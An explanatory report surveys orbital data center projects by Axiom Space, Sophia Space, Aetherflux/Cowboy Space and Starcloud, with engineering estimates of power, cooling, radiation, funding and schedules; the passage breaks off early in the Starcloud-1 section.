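Axiom most likely uses Nvidia's Jetson Orin. Kepler sold Axiom the two computing payloads, and Kepler's own computers on the same satellites use Jetson Orin modules. The timing also fits, because the nodes had been in orbit for two months when Nvidia wrote that Axiom was "using" its platforms. But Axiom's payloads could have a different processor, and Nvidia could also have meant computers on the ground or a server still in development.

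### A petabyte on the station

The ISS node planned for 2027 is the only one with a detailed parts list, and that list includes nothing from Nvidia. Axiom is developing the node with Spacebilt, a California company that builds servers for space. Axiom Space (2025) named Microchip's PIC64-HPSC as the main processor. This radiation-hardened chip was to make its first flight on the node. The chip will manage the servers, direct data from the laser link and run customers' programs. It has some circuits for AI, but as a general-purpose processor it will be much slower than a GPU at running large models.

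The node's main attraction is storage. Phison, a storage hardware maker, is supplying 122.88-terabyte solid-state drives, nine of which would hold more than a petabyte. A Skyloom laser terminal mounted outside the station will connect the servers and AxDCU-1 to satellites at up to 2.5 gigabits per second. Filling a petabyte at that speed would take 37 days of continuous transmission, so a customer with a large archive might do better to load the drives on Earth and send them up on a cargo ship.

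With this node, Axiom would reach its target of at least three connected nodes by 2027. For 2030 and beyond, it aims to grow from kilowatts of processing to megawatts. One megawatt is about five times the peak output of the ISS's solar arrays, so growth on that scale would require large new spacecraft.

### What a station offers a computer

A computer on a space station can use the station's existing solar panels, batteries and radiators. On the ISS, fans or water loops carry heat away from equipment inside, and ammonia loops take it to radiators outside. The ISS also has far more power than a small satellite. NASA has been adding roll-out solar arrays to it for years and, at the end of October 2026, needed two more spacewalks to finish, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA nears end of space station solar array upgrade* (2026).

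Astronauts can also replace failed parts inside the station, which a satellite's owner can't do. This is especially useful for storage. In the beam tests described earlier, the best drive had about a 10% chance of failing permanently in two years at 500 km, so with nine such drives, the chance of losing at least one would be about 60%. Phison's drives may be tougher, and the station's lower orbit and thick walls should reduce the risk.

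Repairs outside the station are much harder. In August 2026, two astronauts removed a failed antenna from the ISS but had no time left to install the spare (Spaceflight Now, *Astronauts remove failed antenna; run out of time to install a spare*, 2026). If the new node's laser terminal broke, repairing it would compete with jobs like that for spacewalk time.

Even inside a space station, an hour of crew time spent changing a drive could cost more than the drive. In 2021, NASA set its prices for commercial users at $130,000 per hour of astronaut time and $20,000 per kilogram of cargo sent up.

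Putting a computer on a crewed station has other disadvantages. Equipment in the cabin must not catch fire, give off harmful gas or become too hot to touch, so engineers must do extra testing before launch. The computer shares power with life support and scientific experiments, which may come first when power is short. The ISS spends more than a third of a typical orbit in the Earth's shadow, which a satellite in a dawn–dusk orbit mostly avoids.

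A station therefore suits a modest computer that serves the crew's experiments or stores valuable data, like the station hardware Axiom has announced. A station's power supply is too small for large amounts of AI computing, and the safety rules are a burden with little benefit for that use.

### Why a government might keep data in orbit

Axiom's intended customers include armed forces, companies and foreign governments. For the American military, it proposes combining data from several satellites to detect threats, and it has mentioned Golden Dome, the planned missile defense system. It also suggests running security software that can spot an intruder in a satellite's computers without help from the ground.

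The best-documented foreign partner is 4iG Space and Defence, part of a Hungarian technology and telecommunications group. It has invested in Axiom and wants to join the data center program. Its chief executive, István Sárhegyi, said in Via Satellite's *4iG Space and Defence CEO Sárhegyi Explains Axiom Space Investment* (2026) that the company wanted "full control over data generation, transmission, and exploitation." 4iG plans to launch its own Hungarian satellites from 2028. In the Axiom project, it would handle data processing and optical ground stations but not build the satellites.

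Computing in orbit could give a small country more control over the data from its imaging satellite. The satellite may spend most of the day out of sight of its own country, so the operator rents ground stations abroad. A computer in orbit could instead analyze the images, and a relay network could send the results directly to a station at home, so no foreign ground station would handle the data. The country would still depend on Axiom and Kepler, which are foreign companies.

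Another reason is backup, because a war or an earthquake that destroyed a country's data centers would not reach a copy in orbit. A government's most important records, such as land titles and population registers, might take up only a few terabytes. At full speed, the ISS node's laser link could receive 10 terabytes in about nine hours.

Axiom exaggerates when it advertises data storage that "operates beyond national jurisdictions." Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it, and on the ISS each partner has jurisdiction over the modules it registered. Axiom is also an American company. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can order technology companies under their authority to hand over data in the companies' control, wherever it is stored. Moving a Hungarian database from Budapest to an Axiom node could therefore make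 it more exposed to American law.

If a government encrypts its backups before sending them to orbit and keeps the key at home, Axiom can hand over only unreadable data. Data is harder to protect during processing, because a computer normally has to decrypt it first. Thieves can't physically reach a server in orbit, but hackers might still get into it by breaching its control system on the ground.

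A government can also store its data safely on Earth. Estonia keeps copies of important databases in a data center in Luxembourg, under an agreement between the two countries that protects the site much like an embassy. A computer in orbit would need a similar agreement for legal protection, and it would be harder to repair and have a slower connection. Orbit makes more sense for data that satellites collect and need to use quickly.

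### The station schedule

Axiom's planned data center on its own space station has been delayed along with the station. Axiom Space (2023) intended to launch its first data center on the station's first module by 2027. The data center would process data from experiments on board and connect to Kepler's network. Axiom has not published the data center's processor or storage capacity.

At that time, Axiom expected to attach four modules to the ISS and separate from it in 2030. Payload's *Axiom Space Adjusts Space Station Plans* explains that NASA then asked for a different assembly order because of its plans to retire the ISS. Under the new plan, a power and cooling module would launch in early 2027 and join a separate habitat module by early 2028. By February 2026, the first module had slipped to 2028 at the earliest, and the second was due slightly less than a year after it, according to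 Payload's *Axiom Space Raises $350M to Fuel Station, Suit Development*. The two would form a station for four people.

The first module of Axiom Station is in final assembly in Turin, and in October 2026 Axiom ordered two solar wings for the second module from the American manufacturer Redwire. Nexithon Technologies' *Two wings for Axiom Station* (2026) notes that neither company disclosed how much power the wings will produce, so outsiders can't tell how much would be left for computers.

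Axiom also needs NASA's business. On 9 October, the agency asked for final proposals for commercial stations, due by 8 December. It expects to choose at least two companies by April 2027. Axiom's main competitors are Blue Origin, Starlab Space and Vast.

Getting people to the station may be a bigger problem. Foust reports that SpaceX has privately told station companies that its Crew Dragon capsule will probably not be available to them, because SpaceX is moving to its much larger Starship. Axiom's chief executive, Jonathan Cirtain, responded, "I don't have a pivot plan." Boeing's troubled Starliner is the only other American capsule likely to be available soon. NASA's safety advisers are also worried, according to *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026). Without regular flights, Axiom Station could not offer crew repairs or new drives, which are its main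 advantages as a place to run computers.

### Money for computing

Axiom has raised a lot of money in 2026, but little of it is clearly meant for computing. In February, Axiom Space (2026) announced $350 million in equity and debt, in a financing led by Type One Ventures, an American venture capital firm, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. By June the total had passed $525 million, and Axiom Space (2026) listed its core programs as human spaceflight, spacesuits and the station. Cirtain said in February that most of the new money would go to the two station modules. Cirtain expected the station to have two sources of income: astronaut training, and research and manufacturing.

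4iG agreed to invest $100 million in Axiom, with $30 million due by the end of 2025 and $70 million by the end of March 2026, according to TelecomTV's *4iG to become anchor investor in Axiom Space*. European Spaceflight's *Hungary’s 4iG to Invest $100 Million in Axiom Space* reports that 4iG initially described the money as funding for Axiom's data center work. Axiom has since described its financing in much broader terms.

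The two companies have also discussed a separate data center project worth another $100 million. Hungarian Conservative's *Hungary’s 4iG Partners with Axiom Space on Orbital Data Centre Project* describes it as a five-year framework. The original commitment was not binding, and neither company appears to have announced a firm contract. Until they do, the Texas grant is the largest published sum reserved for Axiom's computing, at about 1% of what the company raised this year.

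## Sophia Space: passively cooled computing tiles

Sophia Space, a startup in Pasadena, California, is designing a computer for orbit that stays cool without pumps or liquid. The basic unit is a flat panel called TILE, with solar cells on one side, a radiator on the other and processors in between. The name stands for Thermal Integrated LEO Edge, where LEO means low Earth orbit. No TILE has flown yet, but Sophia's software has run on Kepler's satellites.

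The design grew out of research into collecting solar power in space and beaming it to the ground. According to Payload's *Sophia Space Raises $10M for Build Orbital Data Center Tech*, a $100 million grant funded that research, which found beaming physically possible but too expensive. Leon Alkalai, who had spent 32 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, proposed attaching a server and using the power in orbit instead. He founded Sophia in 2023, and on 14 July 2026 the company and Caltech received a patent on the idea, GeekWire reports.

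### From sunlight to waste heat

A TILE is one meter square and one centimeter thick, according to AIAA's *Space-based Data Centers Patent Obtained by Sophia Space, Caltech* (2026). Payload reports that each TILE can power four Jetson Orin modules. GeekWire gives the size as 4 inches square, which must be a mistake because a panel that small would catch about 14 watts of sunlight, less than the largest Orin module needs at its lowest power setting.

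The patent application, *Space-Based Data Centers* (2025), describes the layers. Solar cells cover the side facing the Sun. A thermal break behind them, mostly empty space between two plastic films, keeps their heat away from the electronics. The circuit board and processors come next. The processors touch a heat spreader, a graphite sheet that carries their heat sideways, and an aluminum radiator behind it faces away from the Sun.

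In the application's worked example, the cells supply 259 watts, about 19% of the sunlight that falls on a square meter. Each quarter of the tile gets 64 watts. Converting that power to the voltage the chips need loses a fifth of it and leaves 51 watts, enough for two 25-watt Qualcomm processors. Some versions use one quarter for network switches and a battery instead of processors.

Four of the largest Orins draw 240 watts at full power, but a tile has only 207 watts left for them after the conversion loss. Sophia's chief executive, Rob DeMillo, told Payload that 92% of a tile's energy goes to computing, which would be 238 watts, almost enough for all four. Sophia has not published a measurement. If the lower figure is right, an operator could cap each Orin at about 50 watts.

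Newer chips need more power. NVIDIA lists 40 to 130 watts for one version of its Thor module and 40 to 70 watts for another. A tile could run four of either version at the lowest setting, but four of the 130-watt version at full power would need twice what the cells supply.

### Can a thin panel stay cool?

The rear face has to shed the heat of the processors plus some infrared radiation from the Earth. For a tile at 550 km in a dawn–dusk orbit, with its edge toward the Earth, that adds roughly 55 watts per face. The radiator law then gives the temperature of the rear face, assuming an emissivity of 0.9:

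| Case | Rear face temperature |
|---|---|
| Processors off, perfect thermal break | About −90 °C |
| 259 W of computing, perfect thermal break | 7 °C |
| 400 W of computing, perfect thermal break | 34 °C |
| 259 W of computing, no thermal break | 67 °C |

So a thin panel can shed the heat it generates. At 57 °C, its rear face could shed about 550 watts of computing heat, twice the power the cells in the example supply.

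The last row of the table shows why the thermal break matters. Solar cells absorb about 90% of sunlight and turn only a fifth of that into electricity. The rest, more than 900 watts, stays in the front face as heat. By the same law, the front settles a little above 100 °C, which agrees with the figure in the patent application. If that heat could flow freely to the back, the whole tile would reach 67 °C, and the chips, which run hotter than the radiator, would have little margin. A real break leaks some heat, so a working tile's radiator temperature should fall between the two 259-watt cases.

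Cold may cause more trouble than heat. An idle tile with a very good thermal break would become far too cold for its battery. Aerospace America reports that part of the solar power goes to heaters that keep the batteries and memory within their temperature limits.

The calculation also assumes that heat spreads evenly over the rear face, although it comes from a few small chips. If a 60-watt processor sat in the middle of a quarter tile, on a graphite sheet 1 mm thick, the graphite under the chip would be roughly 9 °C warmer than at the edge. (Sophia has not published the sheet's actual thickness.) With an aluminum sheet of the same thickness, the difference would be around 70 °C, which explains the choice of graphite.

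This ties the design to small processors. An H100 can draw 700 watts, the output of nearly three tiles, and would create a hot spot of well over 100 °C on the same sheet. According to ServerNews' *Sophia Space запустила на спутниках Kepler ПО для орбитальных вычислений* (2026), Sophia has shown interest in Nvidia's Space-1 module. If Space-1 has four GPUs and draws the estimated 9 to 13 kilowatts, it would need the power of 35 to 50 tiles in one place, and Sophia would have to give up much of the design's simplicity.

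### Tiles compared with a central computer

The usual alternative is to put all the processors in one block and pump their heat to a separate radiator. Alkalai told GeekWire that this works only up to a certain power level and then becomes "almost impossible to do." Each added tile has its own power supply and radiator, so no pipe or power cable has to grow with the array. The tiles also have no coolant to leak, and if debris punctures one, the others keep working.

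The saving is probably smaller than Sophia suggests. DeMillo compared the 92% figure with 66 to 72% for systems with heat pumps, which work like refrigerators and use a lot of power. A plain coolant loop needs power only to pump the liquid, so it would compare much better. Forethought puts cooling hardware at just 2 to 5% of the total cost of an orbital data center, although that estimate depends on untried lightweight radiators.

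Tiles also can't share power, because only optical fibers connect them. When one tile is busy and another is idle, software has to move work to the idle one. In a central block, by contrast, one large processor can use the output of the whole solar array.

Communication between chips is a bigger sacrifice. The patent application describes a module 60 meters on a side with a power of about 1 megawatt. Data leaving a tile passes through a local switch to a larger set of switches near the center, and then to a router that handles traffic with other modules and the ground. The capacity of these links matters more than their length, because light crosses 60 meters of fiber in 0.3 microseconds. The largest Orin has a built-in 10-gigabit network port, while a Rubin GPU in one of Nvidia's racks can exchange 3.6 terabytes per second with its neighbors, almost 3,000 times as much. Sophia could add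 faster ports, but it has not published the speed of its fiber links.

For many jobs this doesn't matter. An Orin with 64 GB of memory can run a model of about 50 billion parameters, at one byte each, to answer questions without exchanging data with other chips. A model with a trillion parameters would need at least 16 Orins, or four tiles, which would have to exchange results for every word. Training a large model would be harder still. CleanTechnica (2026) reports that Igor Bargatin, a University of Pennsylvania engineer working on a different orbital design, expects laser links to be too slow for training but fast enough for queries.

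A thin panel also gives its chips little protection from radiation. The earlier dose estimates for low orbit assume a centimeter of aluminum around the chips, but an entire TILE is only a centimeter thick. Its processors would therefore receive a larger dose unless Sophia added local shielding, which would add weight. The patent application lists 800 km as the preferred altitude and describes the radiation there as low, but by Forethought's figures the dose there is 7 to 13 times the dose at 550 km.

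### The software test on Kepler's satellites

An array of tiles needs software that can manage it without a technician. Sophia's is called the Sophia Orbital Operating System (SOOS). It monitors each tile's temperature and workload, moves work away from tiles that are too hot or have failed, and installs security updates.

In April 2026, Sophia and Kepler agreed to try SOOS in orbit. They planned to upload it to one Kepler satellite, then start and configure it on six GPUs across two spacecraft, according to The American Bazaar. Payload's *Sophia Space and Kepler Sign Agreement to Demo ODC Tech* reported that SOOS would run in a container isolated from the rest of the network's software.

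The upload took place on schedule, and on 18 November Sophia Space (2026) announced the first deployment of SOOS in space, on several Kepler satellites. EconoTimes' *Sophia Space Begins In-Orbit Trial of Software on Kepler Satellites* (2026) notes that the company did not identify the satellites or release any measurements. It also repeats a more detailed account from Payload, in which SOOS ran on several processors aboard each of two spacecraft and moved between them over an optical link. This account is close to the April plan, but Sophia's announcement did not confirm it, and no published account seems to specify whether the test used all six GPUs.

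The test is relevant to the tiles because Kepler's satellites carry Jetson Orins, the same family of processors that Sophia has chosen. But it could not test the tiles' passive cooling, since the Orins sit inside ordinary satellites with their own radiators. Software in an isolated container probably can't control much of the host's power or temperature, so the part of SOOS that manages heat may still be untested in orbit. The April plan mentioned AI weather forecasting and tracking objects in space as possible uses, but Sophia has not said that it tried either.

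### Customers and larger arrays

Sophia wants to sell computing to companies that already have satellites. DeMillo told Payload that these companies throw out most of the data from their sensors. Likely buyers include shipping companies, agencies that fight wildfires and armed forces that need missile warnings.

Aerospace America describes three sizes of product. The smallest is a single tile or a small rack attached to a customer's satellite or a space station. It has its own solar cells, so it takes no power from the host. The middle size is a cluster of about 40 tiles, with roughly 10 kilowatts of power, that flies near the customer's satellites and exchanges data with them by laser. The largest is an orbital data center of about 2,500 tiles, where Sophia plans to offer managed hosting, in which it runs the computers for its customers, and colocation, in which customers rent space and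 power for their own equipment. DeMillo expects to replace the hardware about every six years.

DeMillo puts the largest array's power at 1 megawatt, or 400 watts per tile. The same number of the 259-watt tiles in the patent application would produce only about 650 kilowatts. To reach a megawatt, Sophia would need cells that convert nearly 30% of sunlight into electricity. The best spacecraft cells can do this, but they cost much more. The rear face could still shed the heat, as the 400-watt row in the table shows.

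With four of the largest Orins per tile, the array would have 10,000 Orins. Together they would have about the same peak rate, for 8-bit numbers without sparsity, as one Kyber Galaxy, Nvidia's 72-GPU machine for orbit, but would draw roughly three times as much power. Sophia would presumably use newer chips by the time it built such an array.

DeMillo also says that the array would fold up to fit on a Falcon 9. That is believable by volume, because 2,500 tiles stacked flat take up 25 cubic meters. Weight is a harder limit, and Sophia has not published the weight of a tile. Just one sheet of graphite and one of aluminum, each 1 mm thick, would add up to about 5 kg per tile, or more than 12 metric tons for the array. Unfolded, the array would cover the same area as the International Space Station's solar array.

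The patent application also describes a larger system, in which 100 of the 60-meter modules fly in a line about a kilometer apart and together use 100 megawatts. Nobody appears to have scheduled anything on that scale.

### Schedule and funding

| Step | Target date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build two TILEs and test them on the ground | 2026 | Assembly photographed in Sophia's laboratory; no test results published |
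| Run SOOS on Kepler's satellites | End of 2026 | Installed in November; no measurements published |
| Fly one TILE with four GPUs | 2027 | Satellite supplier chosen |
| Sell TILEs to customers | 2028 | Planned |
| Fly four to six satellites | 2029–2030 | Planned |
| Operate full orbital data centers | About 2030 or later | Concept |

The first TILE is due to fly on a Nova, a standard satellite body made by Apex. It will run AI models on data from the satellite's sensors, according to Payload's *Sophia Space Raises $7M, Taps Apex for 2027 Demo Flight*. This will be the first test of the cooling in orbit, but a single tile can't test the links between tiles or the unfolding of a large array. Earlier in the year, Sophia said the flight would take place in late 2027 or early 2028, so a small delay would push it into 2028, when sales are supposed to begin. In January, the company still expected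 to have products available in 2027.

Sophia has raised about $22 million, including a $10 million seed round and $7 million announced in June through SAFEs, agreements that give investors shares later. Via Satellite's *Sophia Space Raises $7M, Selects Apex Space Bus for Orbital Compute Demo* (2026) reports that one of the June investors was EverGreen, a network of former Nvidia employees. Neither account lists Nvidia itself as an investor.

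In September, Sophia and the leasing company SLI set terms for $300 million to finance ten satellites through a long-term operating lease, but the agreement is still only a framework (Boyle, 2026, *Sophia Space and SLI set the terms for a $300M deal*). Under such a lease, the leasing company normally owns the equipment and the user pays rent, so the money would not be available for developing the tiles. Sophia Space (2026) also announced a partnership with Redwire, Axiom's solar wing supplier, to work on infrastructure for orbital data centers.

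The framework comes to $30 million per satellite, or $5 million a year before interest over the hardware's planned six-year life. Sophia does not appear to have said how many tiles each satellite will carry. If it were 40, with four Orins per tile, Sophia would have to earn about $31,000 a year from every Orin, a module that costs a few thousand dollars on Earth. Customers would pay that much only for work that has to be done in orbit.

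## Aetherflux: from beamed solar power to orbital computing

Aetherflux, a startup in San Carlos, California, originally planned to beam solar power to the ground but, like Sophia's founder, decided to use it in orbit instead. It announced an orbital data center in December 2025. In May 2026 it renamed itself Cowboy Space Corporation and raised $275 million to build its own rockets. Its first satellite launched in October to test beaming power to the ground.

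### The first plan

Baiju Bhatt, a co-founder of the stock-trading app Robinhood, started Aetherflux in 2024 with about $10 million of his own money. Engineers had studied solar power from space for more than half a century. They focused mostly on huge arrays in geostationary orbit, 36,000 km up, which would stay above the same place on the ground and send power down as microwaves. Bhatt told SpaceNews in October 2024 that nobody had built one because the design is "all or nothing," with no small version to learn from.

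Such systems have to be large because every beam spreads as it travels. The smallest spot a beam can make is roughly:

spot width = 2.44 × wavelength × distance ÷ transmitter width

A transmitter 1 km wide in geostationary orbit, using microwaves 12 cm long, makes a spot about 10 km wide on the ground. Aetherflux chose infrared lasers, whose wavelength is about 100,000 times shorter, and a much lower orbit. From 550 km up, a 13-centimeter opening can make a spot 10 meters wide, according to Undecided's *why space based solar isnt entirely stupid*, and a small satellite can carry an opening of that size. Freethink's *The billionaire building space lasers to power Earth* reports that Aetherflux hoped eventually to make the receivers movable and as small as 5 meters across.

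The disadvantage of a low orbit is that each satellite can serve a receiver only briefly. Henri Barde, a former power-systems specialist at the European Space Agency, estimated that it would have about ten minutes before dropping below the horizon. It would also have to aim its beam to within about a microradian. At that distance, an error of one microradian moves the spot by half a meter.

Aetherflux planned about 100 satellites that would take over from one another, with batteries for the time they spend in the Earth's shadow. That may be too few, because even if they were spaced evenly around the globe, a receiver would have a satellite higher than 30 degrees above the horizon at most 40% of the time. About four would be above the horizon at any moment, but at angles below 30 degrees the beam has to cross more than twice as much air as from overhead.

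Aetherflux planned to sell first to military bases in places where fuel is hard to deliver. In February 2025, the US Department of Defense announced that it would help pay for the first demonstration.

### What the laser loses

The system turns sunlight into electricity, electricity into laser light, and the light back into electricity on the ground. Good spacecraft solar cells convert about 30% of sunlight. Undecided, drawing partly on Barde, writes that the laser loses about half its power as heat and that the receiver captures less than half of the light. It estimates that each kilowatt delivered takes about 5 kilowatts at the laser, which implies 40% for the last step. For one square meter of solar cells, the chain looks like this:

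| Step | Efficiency | Power left |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight in orbit | – | 1,361 W |
| Solar cells | 30% | 408 W |
| Laser | 50% | 204 W |
| Air and receiver | 40% | 82 W |

About 6% of the sunlight arrives as usable electricity, so delivering a kilowatt to the ground takes about 12 square meters of cells in orbit. Storing the power in a battery first would lose a little more, and thick cloud would block the beam. Microwaves pass through clouds and lose much less power, since sending and receiving are each about 80% efficient, but they need the giant antennas.

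Ordinary solar panels covering a spot 10 meters wide, or 79 square meters, would produce about 16 kilowatts at noon. A satellite that delivered 1 kilowatt for a ten-minute pass would supply a sixth of a kilowatt-hour, about enough to boil a kettle. A diesel generator gets roughly 3 kilowatt-hours from a liter of fuel, so the satellite would need about 18 passes to save one liter. To replace a fuel convoy, Aetherflux would have needed many satellites, each far more powerful than this.

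The beam also has to be safe. When delivering 1 kilowatt, its average intensity over the spot would be only about 3% of full sunlight, but infrared light is invisible and the eye can focus a laser to a tiny point. Aetherflux planned for the satellite to contact the receiver before firing and to shut the beam off if a bird or an airplane interrupted it.

Cost was the older objection. In January 2024, NASA found that the designs it studied would cost 12 to 80 times as much as renewable energy on the ground. Bhatt replied that the study dealt mainly with very large systems and included little about how to get started. A small satellite makes the first test cheaper but does not reduce the losses in the table.

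### Using the power in orbit

On 9 December 2025, Aetherflux announced Galactic Brain, a planned constellation of data center satellites. The company targeted the first quarter of 2027 for the first satellite (Aetherflux, 2025). Techstrong.it reported that optical links would connect the satellites. Aetherflux gave few other details, according to ISS Tracker's *Space-based solar power startup Aetherflux enters orbital data center race*.

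Aetherflux based its public argument on time, saying that data centers on Earth take five to eight years to build, largely because of the wait for land and electricity. *Startup announces 'Galactic Brain' project* quotes Bhatt's view that the race for artificial general intelligence is "fundamentally a race for compute capacity," and therefore for energy.

The losses in beaming power are another good reason for the switch. The 5 kilowatts that a laser needs to deliver 1 kilowatt could instead run nearly four H100 GPUs, including their share of the server's power. If each GPU rented for $2 an hour, they would earn almost $8 an hour. The kilowatt-hour delivered to the ground in that time might be worth 15 cents on an ordinary grid, or a few dollars at a remote base. Computing would therefore bring in more revenue, though the cost of the chips would make the difference in profit smaller. A computing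 satellite also needs only a weak laser to send down its results.

For a few months the company pursued both businesses (Ahmad, 2026, *Aetherflux*). By May, Bhatt was calling power beaming "a building block" and saying the long-term focus was using the power in orbit for AI (SpaceNews, *Cowboy raises $275 million to build rockets with orbital data center*).

### A new name and a rocket

Aetherflux announced its new name and the $275 million on 11 May 2026, eight weeks after Nvidia named it as a user of its platforms. Bhatt said the name suited the scale of the new plans. Most of the business would now be rockets and computing, according to Payload's *Aetherflux Rebrands, Pivots Business—and Raises $275M*.

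Index Ventures led the round, which valued the company at $2 billion. The firm had also led a $50 million round in 2025. Bhatt said the company had raised about $365 million in total.

Cowboy decided to build a rocket because Bhatt could not buy enough launches. Universe Magazine's *Cowboys chipped in for a rocket to launch AI into orbit* reports that Bhatt negotiated with several launch companies but found none with enough capacity at a competitive price. Bhatt also expected most of them to put their own payloads first. Other satellite companies face the same shortage, but few have decided to develop their own rockets.

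*Cowboy Raises $275M and Files for 20,000 Orbital Data Centers* (Warfield, 2026) reports that three days after closing the round, Cowboy asked the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates satellite radio links in the United States, for permission to launch up to 20,000 satellites. Cowboy calls the constellation Stampede. Each satellite would be the upper stage of its own rocket, so launching all 20,000 would take 55 years at one launch a day. The number in the filing is a maximum and a poor guide to what Cowboy will build.

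### Big Iron

Cowboy presented the rocket, called Big Iron, in late October. It is 86 meters tall, made of stainless steel and narrow enough to travel by road. Nine engines burning methane and liquid oxygen would give it about 1.6 times the thrust of a Falcon 9. *Cowboy Space Reveals Big Iron Data Center Rocket* (Woodburn, 2026) gives its capacity as more than 15 metric tons to a sun-synchronous orbit, the type that includes dawn–dusk orbits. In May the target was 20 to 25 tons, but Cowboy did not specify the orbit, and a rocket can carry less to near-polar orbits such as sun-synchronous ones.

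A rocket's upper stage normally becomes waste after releasing its satellite. Big Iron's upper stage would instead unfold into a data center measuring 132 by 73 meters, larger than a soccer field, with a megawatt of power. The rocket's skin would become the radiator. Joseph Yaffe, Cowboy's chief operating officer, argued that anyone who launches an ordinary satellite with separate radiators is "paying for that same metal twice." The ammonia propellant would also serve as coolant, and the nitrogen that pressurizes the stage would also push out the solar wings.

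Each satellite would carry five racks of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, or 360 GPUs if the racks have the usual 72. In May, Cowboy Space had said it was working with Nvidia to fly Space-1 modules, which Nvidia has since dropped from its website. The racks in the October design seem closer to Kyber Galaxy, but Nvidia announced that machine five weeks later and did not name Cowboy as a customer.

The power figures are consistent. Five of Nvidia's ground racks draw 935 kilowatts at their middle setting. At the solar panel rates given earlier, generating a megawatt takes 3,700 to 5,100 square meters of panels, about half the satellite's footprint or less.

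Cooling is harder to reconcile with the design. At 57 °C, close to the practical limit for GPUs, shedding a megawatt of heat takes about 1,650 square meters of radiating surface. If the part left in orbit is half as long as the whole rocket and 5 meters wide, and its skin opens out to radiate from both faces, it would provide only 1,350 square meters. Since these assumptions are generous, Cowboy will probably have to add radiators or slow the chips down, which would undo some of the saving that Yaffe described.

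Weight will be a constraint too. Turyshev estimates that a complete 1-megawatt data center weighs 34 to 59 tons. Big Iron's 15-ton capacity doesn't include the stage's own metal, but even if that metal contributed another 10 tons, the total of 25 tons would be well below that range.

### What has flown

| Mission | Purpose | Launch date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason-1 | Send power to the ground by laser | 1 October 2026 | In orbit; no beaming result published |
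| Reason-2 | Run GPUs for customers | 2027 | Planned |
| First Big Iron | Put a 1-megawatt data center in orbit | Late 2028 | Part of an engine tested |

Reason-1 was one of 130 payloads on the same SpaceX rideshare as Google's Suncatcher satellite, Boyle reported in *SpaceX's rideshare launch kicks off milestone mission for Starfish Space's first Otter* (2026). In 2024, Aetherflux had expected Reason-1 to fly by early 2026. The satellite uses a standard body from Apex, which will also supply Sophia's. Yaffe told Woodburn in late October that the first beaming attempt would probably come within a few weeks and that tests had found "zero red flags." Cowboy does not appear to have announced a result.

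According to *Aetherflux Raises $50m, Eyes 2026 Laser Power Beaming Demo* (Reim, 2025), the company aimed in April 2025 to transmit about 1 kilowatt. Cowboy now describes the laser as "kilowatt-class." If a kilowatt of light leaves the satellite, the ground station would get about 400 watts by the estimate above. American military researchers sent 800 watts over 8 km on the ground in May 2025, so the novelty of the satellite demonstration would be the distance and the pointing of the beam.

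A successful power-beaming test would provide little evidence that orbital data centers can work, because their processors would sit beside the solar panels and not need beamed power. Aiming a narrow laser at the ground is also useful for communications, but a data link needs far less power.

The launch date of the first computing satellite is less clear. In May, Bhatt still expected to launch the first Galactic Brain satellite, carrying Space-1 modules, early in 2027. Howell (2026), in *Cowboy Space raises $275 million to launch AI data centers*, described a different mission for that year, a group of satellites for laser communications. By October, Cowboy planned to launch Reason-2 but gave no month. Reason-2 will run GPUs for companies and government customers, including a project to process weather data for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Cowboy does not appear to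 have said which GPUs it will carry or whether it is Galactic Brain under a new name. It will need another company's rocket because Big Iron won't be ready.

### One startup, two hard projects

SpaceNews called the launch market "notoriously challenging" and noted in May that Cowboy had not explained how it would enter the market or launch often enough. Data Center Frontier's *Cowboy Space and the Case for Orbital AI Data Centers* also described significant engineering challenges. Yaffe acknowledged that government customers "want to see a completed rocket."

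The history of Falcon 9 supports these doubts. SpaceX took eight years from its founding to first fly the rocket, and spent about $300 million developing it. Cowboy hopes to fly a larger rocket about four years after its founding. Before adjusting for inflation, it has raised only slightly more than SpaceX spent on Falcon 9, and that money also has to pay for satellites.

In Cowboy's favor, it has hired experienced people, including SpaceX's former director of launch operations and a former leader of Blue Origin's engine and booster work. In October, it tested its engine's combustion chamber at a NASA site. A team of about 30 had built and tested the chamber in 90 days, and Yaffe said the company was almost a year ahead of schedule. But the chamber is only part of an engine, and Cowboy still has to show that the pumps work and that nine engines can run together. *Cowboy Space unveils 'Big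 Iron' rocket to launch 20,000 AI data centers* (Wall, 2026) gives late 2028 as the target for the first flight, so the lead has not brought the launch date forward.

Even if the first flight were on schedule, it wouldn't settle Bhatt's argument about time. By Aetherflux's own figures, a developer who started on a data center in December 2025 would finish it between late 2030 and late 2033. A large data center on the ground uses 100 megawatts or more. To match that by the end of 2030, Cowboy would have to launch 100 Big Irons in the two years after the first.

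Cowboy is building its rocket and data center as one vehicle, Big Iron, so a delay to the rocket would also delay its large satellites. A company such as Starcloud, by contrast, can redesign its satellites for another rocket if Starship is late. Cowboy also plans to sell space on Big Iron to outside customers whose payloads need up to a megawatt of power. That could bring in money before the computing business does, but it also depends on Big Iron.

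## Starcloud-1: the first data center GPU in orbit

Starcloud, a startup in Redmond, Washington, put an Nvidia H100 into orbit in November 2025, a month before Aetherflux announced its first data center satellite. Like Aetherflux and Sophia Space, it started with the idea of solar power from space. Philip Johnston, now the chief executive, and co-founder Ezra Feilden concluded that beaming the power to Earth would waste most of it, and in 2024 they published a white paper that proposed putting data centers in orbit instead.

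Starcloud's first satellite, Starcloud-1, weighs 60 kg and is about the size of a small refrigerator. Starcloud (2026) says it designed, built and launched the satellite in 21 months with $3 million in funding. According to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*, the main aim was to test whether a high-power GPU can work reliably in a vacuum, under radiation and through repeated heating and cooling.

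The satellite left Cape Canaveral on a Falcon 9 rideshare on 2 November and separated from the rocket 73 minutes after liftoff, according to SatNOGS's *STARCLOUD-1*, a page in a database kept by volunteer radio observers. A few weeks later, Johnston told The Daniel Mazur Podcast that the initial checks were not yet finished. Starcloud announced its first AI results in December.

### Power and cooling in a small satellite

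Starcloud does not appear to have published the satellite's power supply, but two of its statements allow an estimate. The company says its second satellite will generate 100 times as much power as Starcloud-1, and Johnston put the second satellite's power at about 8 kilowatts in Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings*, a podcast interview. This implies about 80 watts for Starcloud-1, which a third of a square meter of solar panel could supply. Both of the company's figures are round, so the true number could be quite different.

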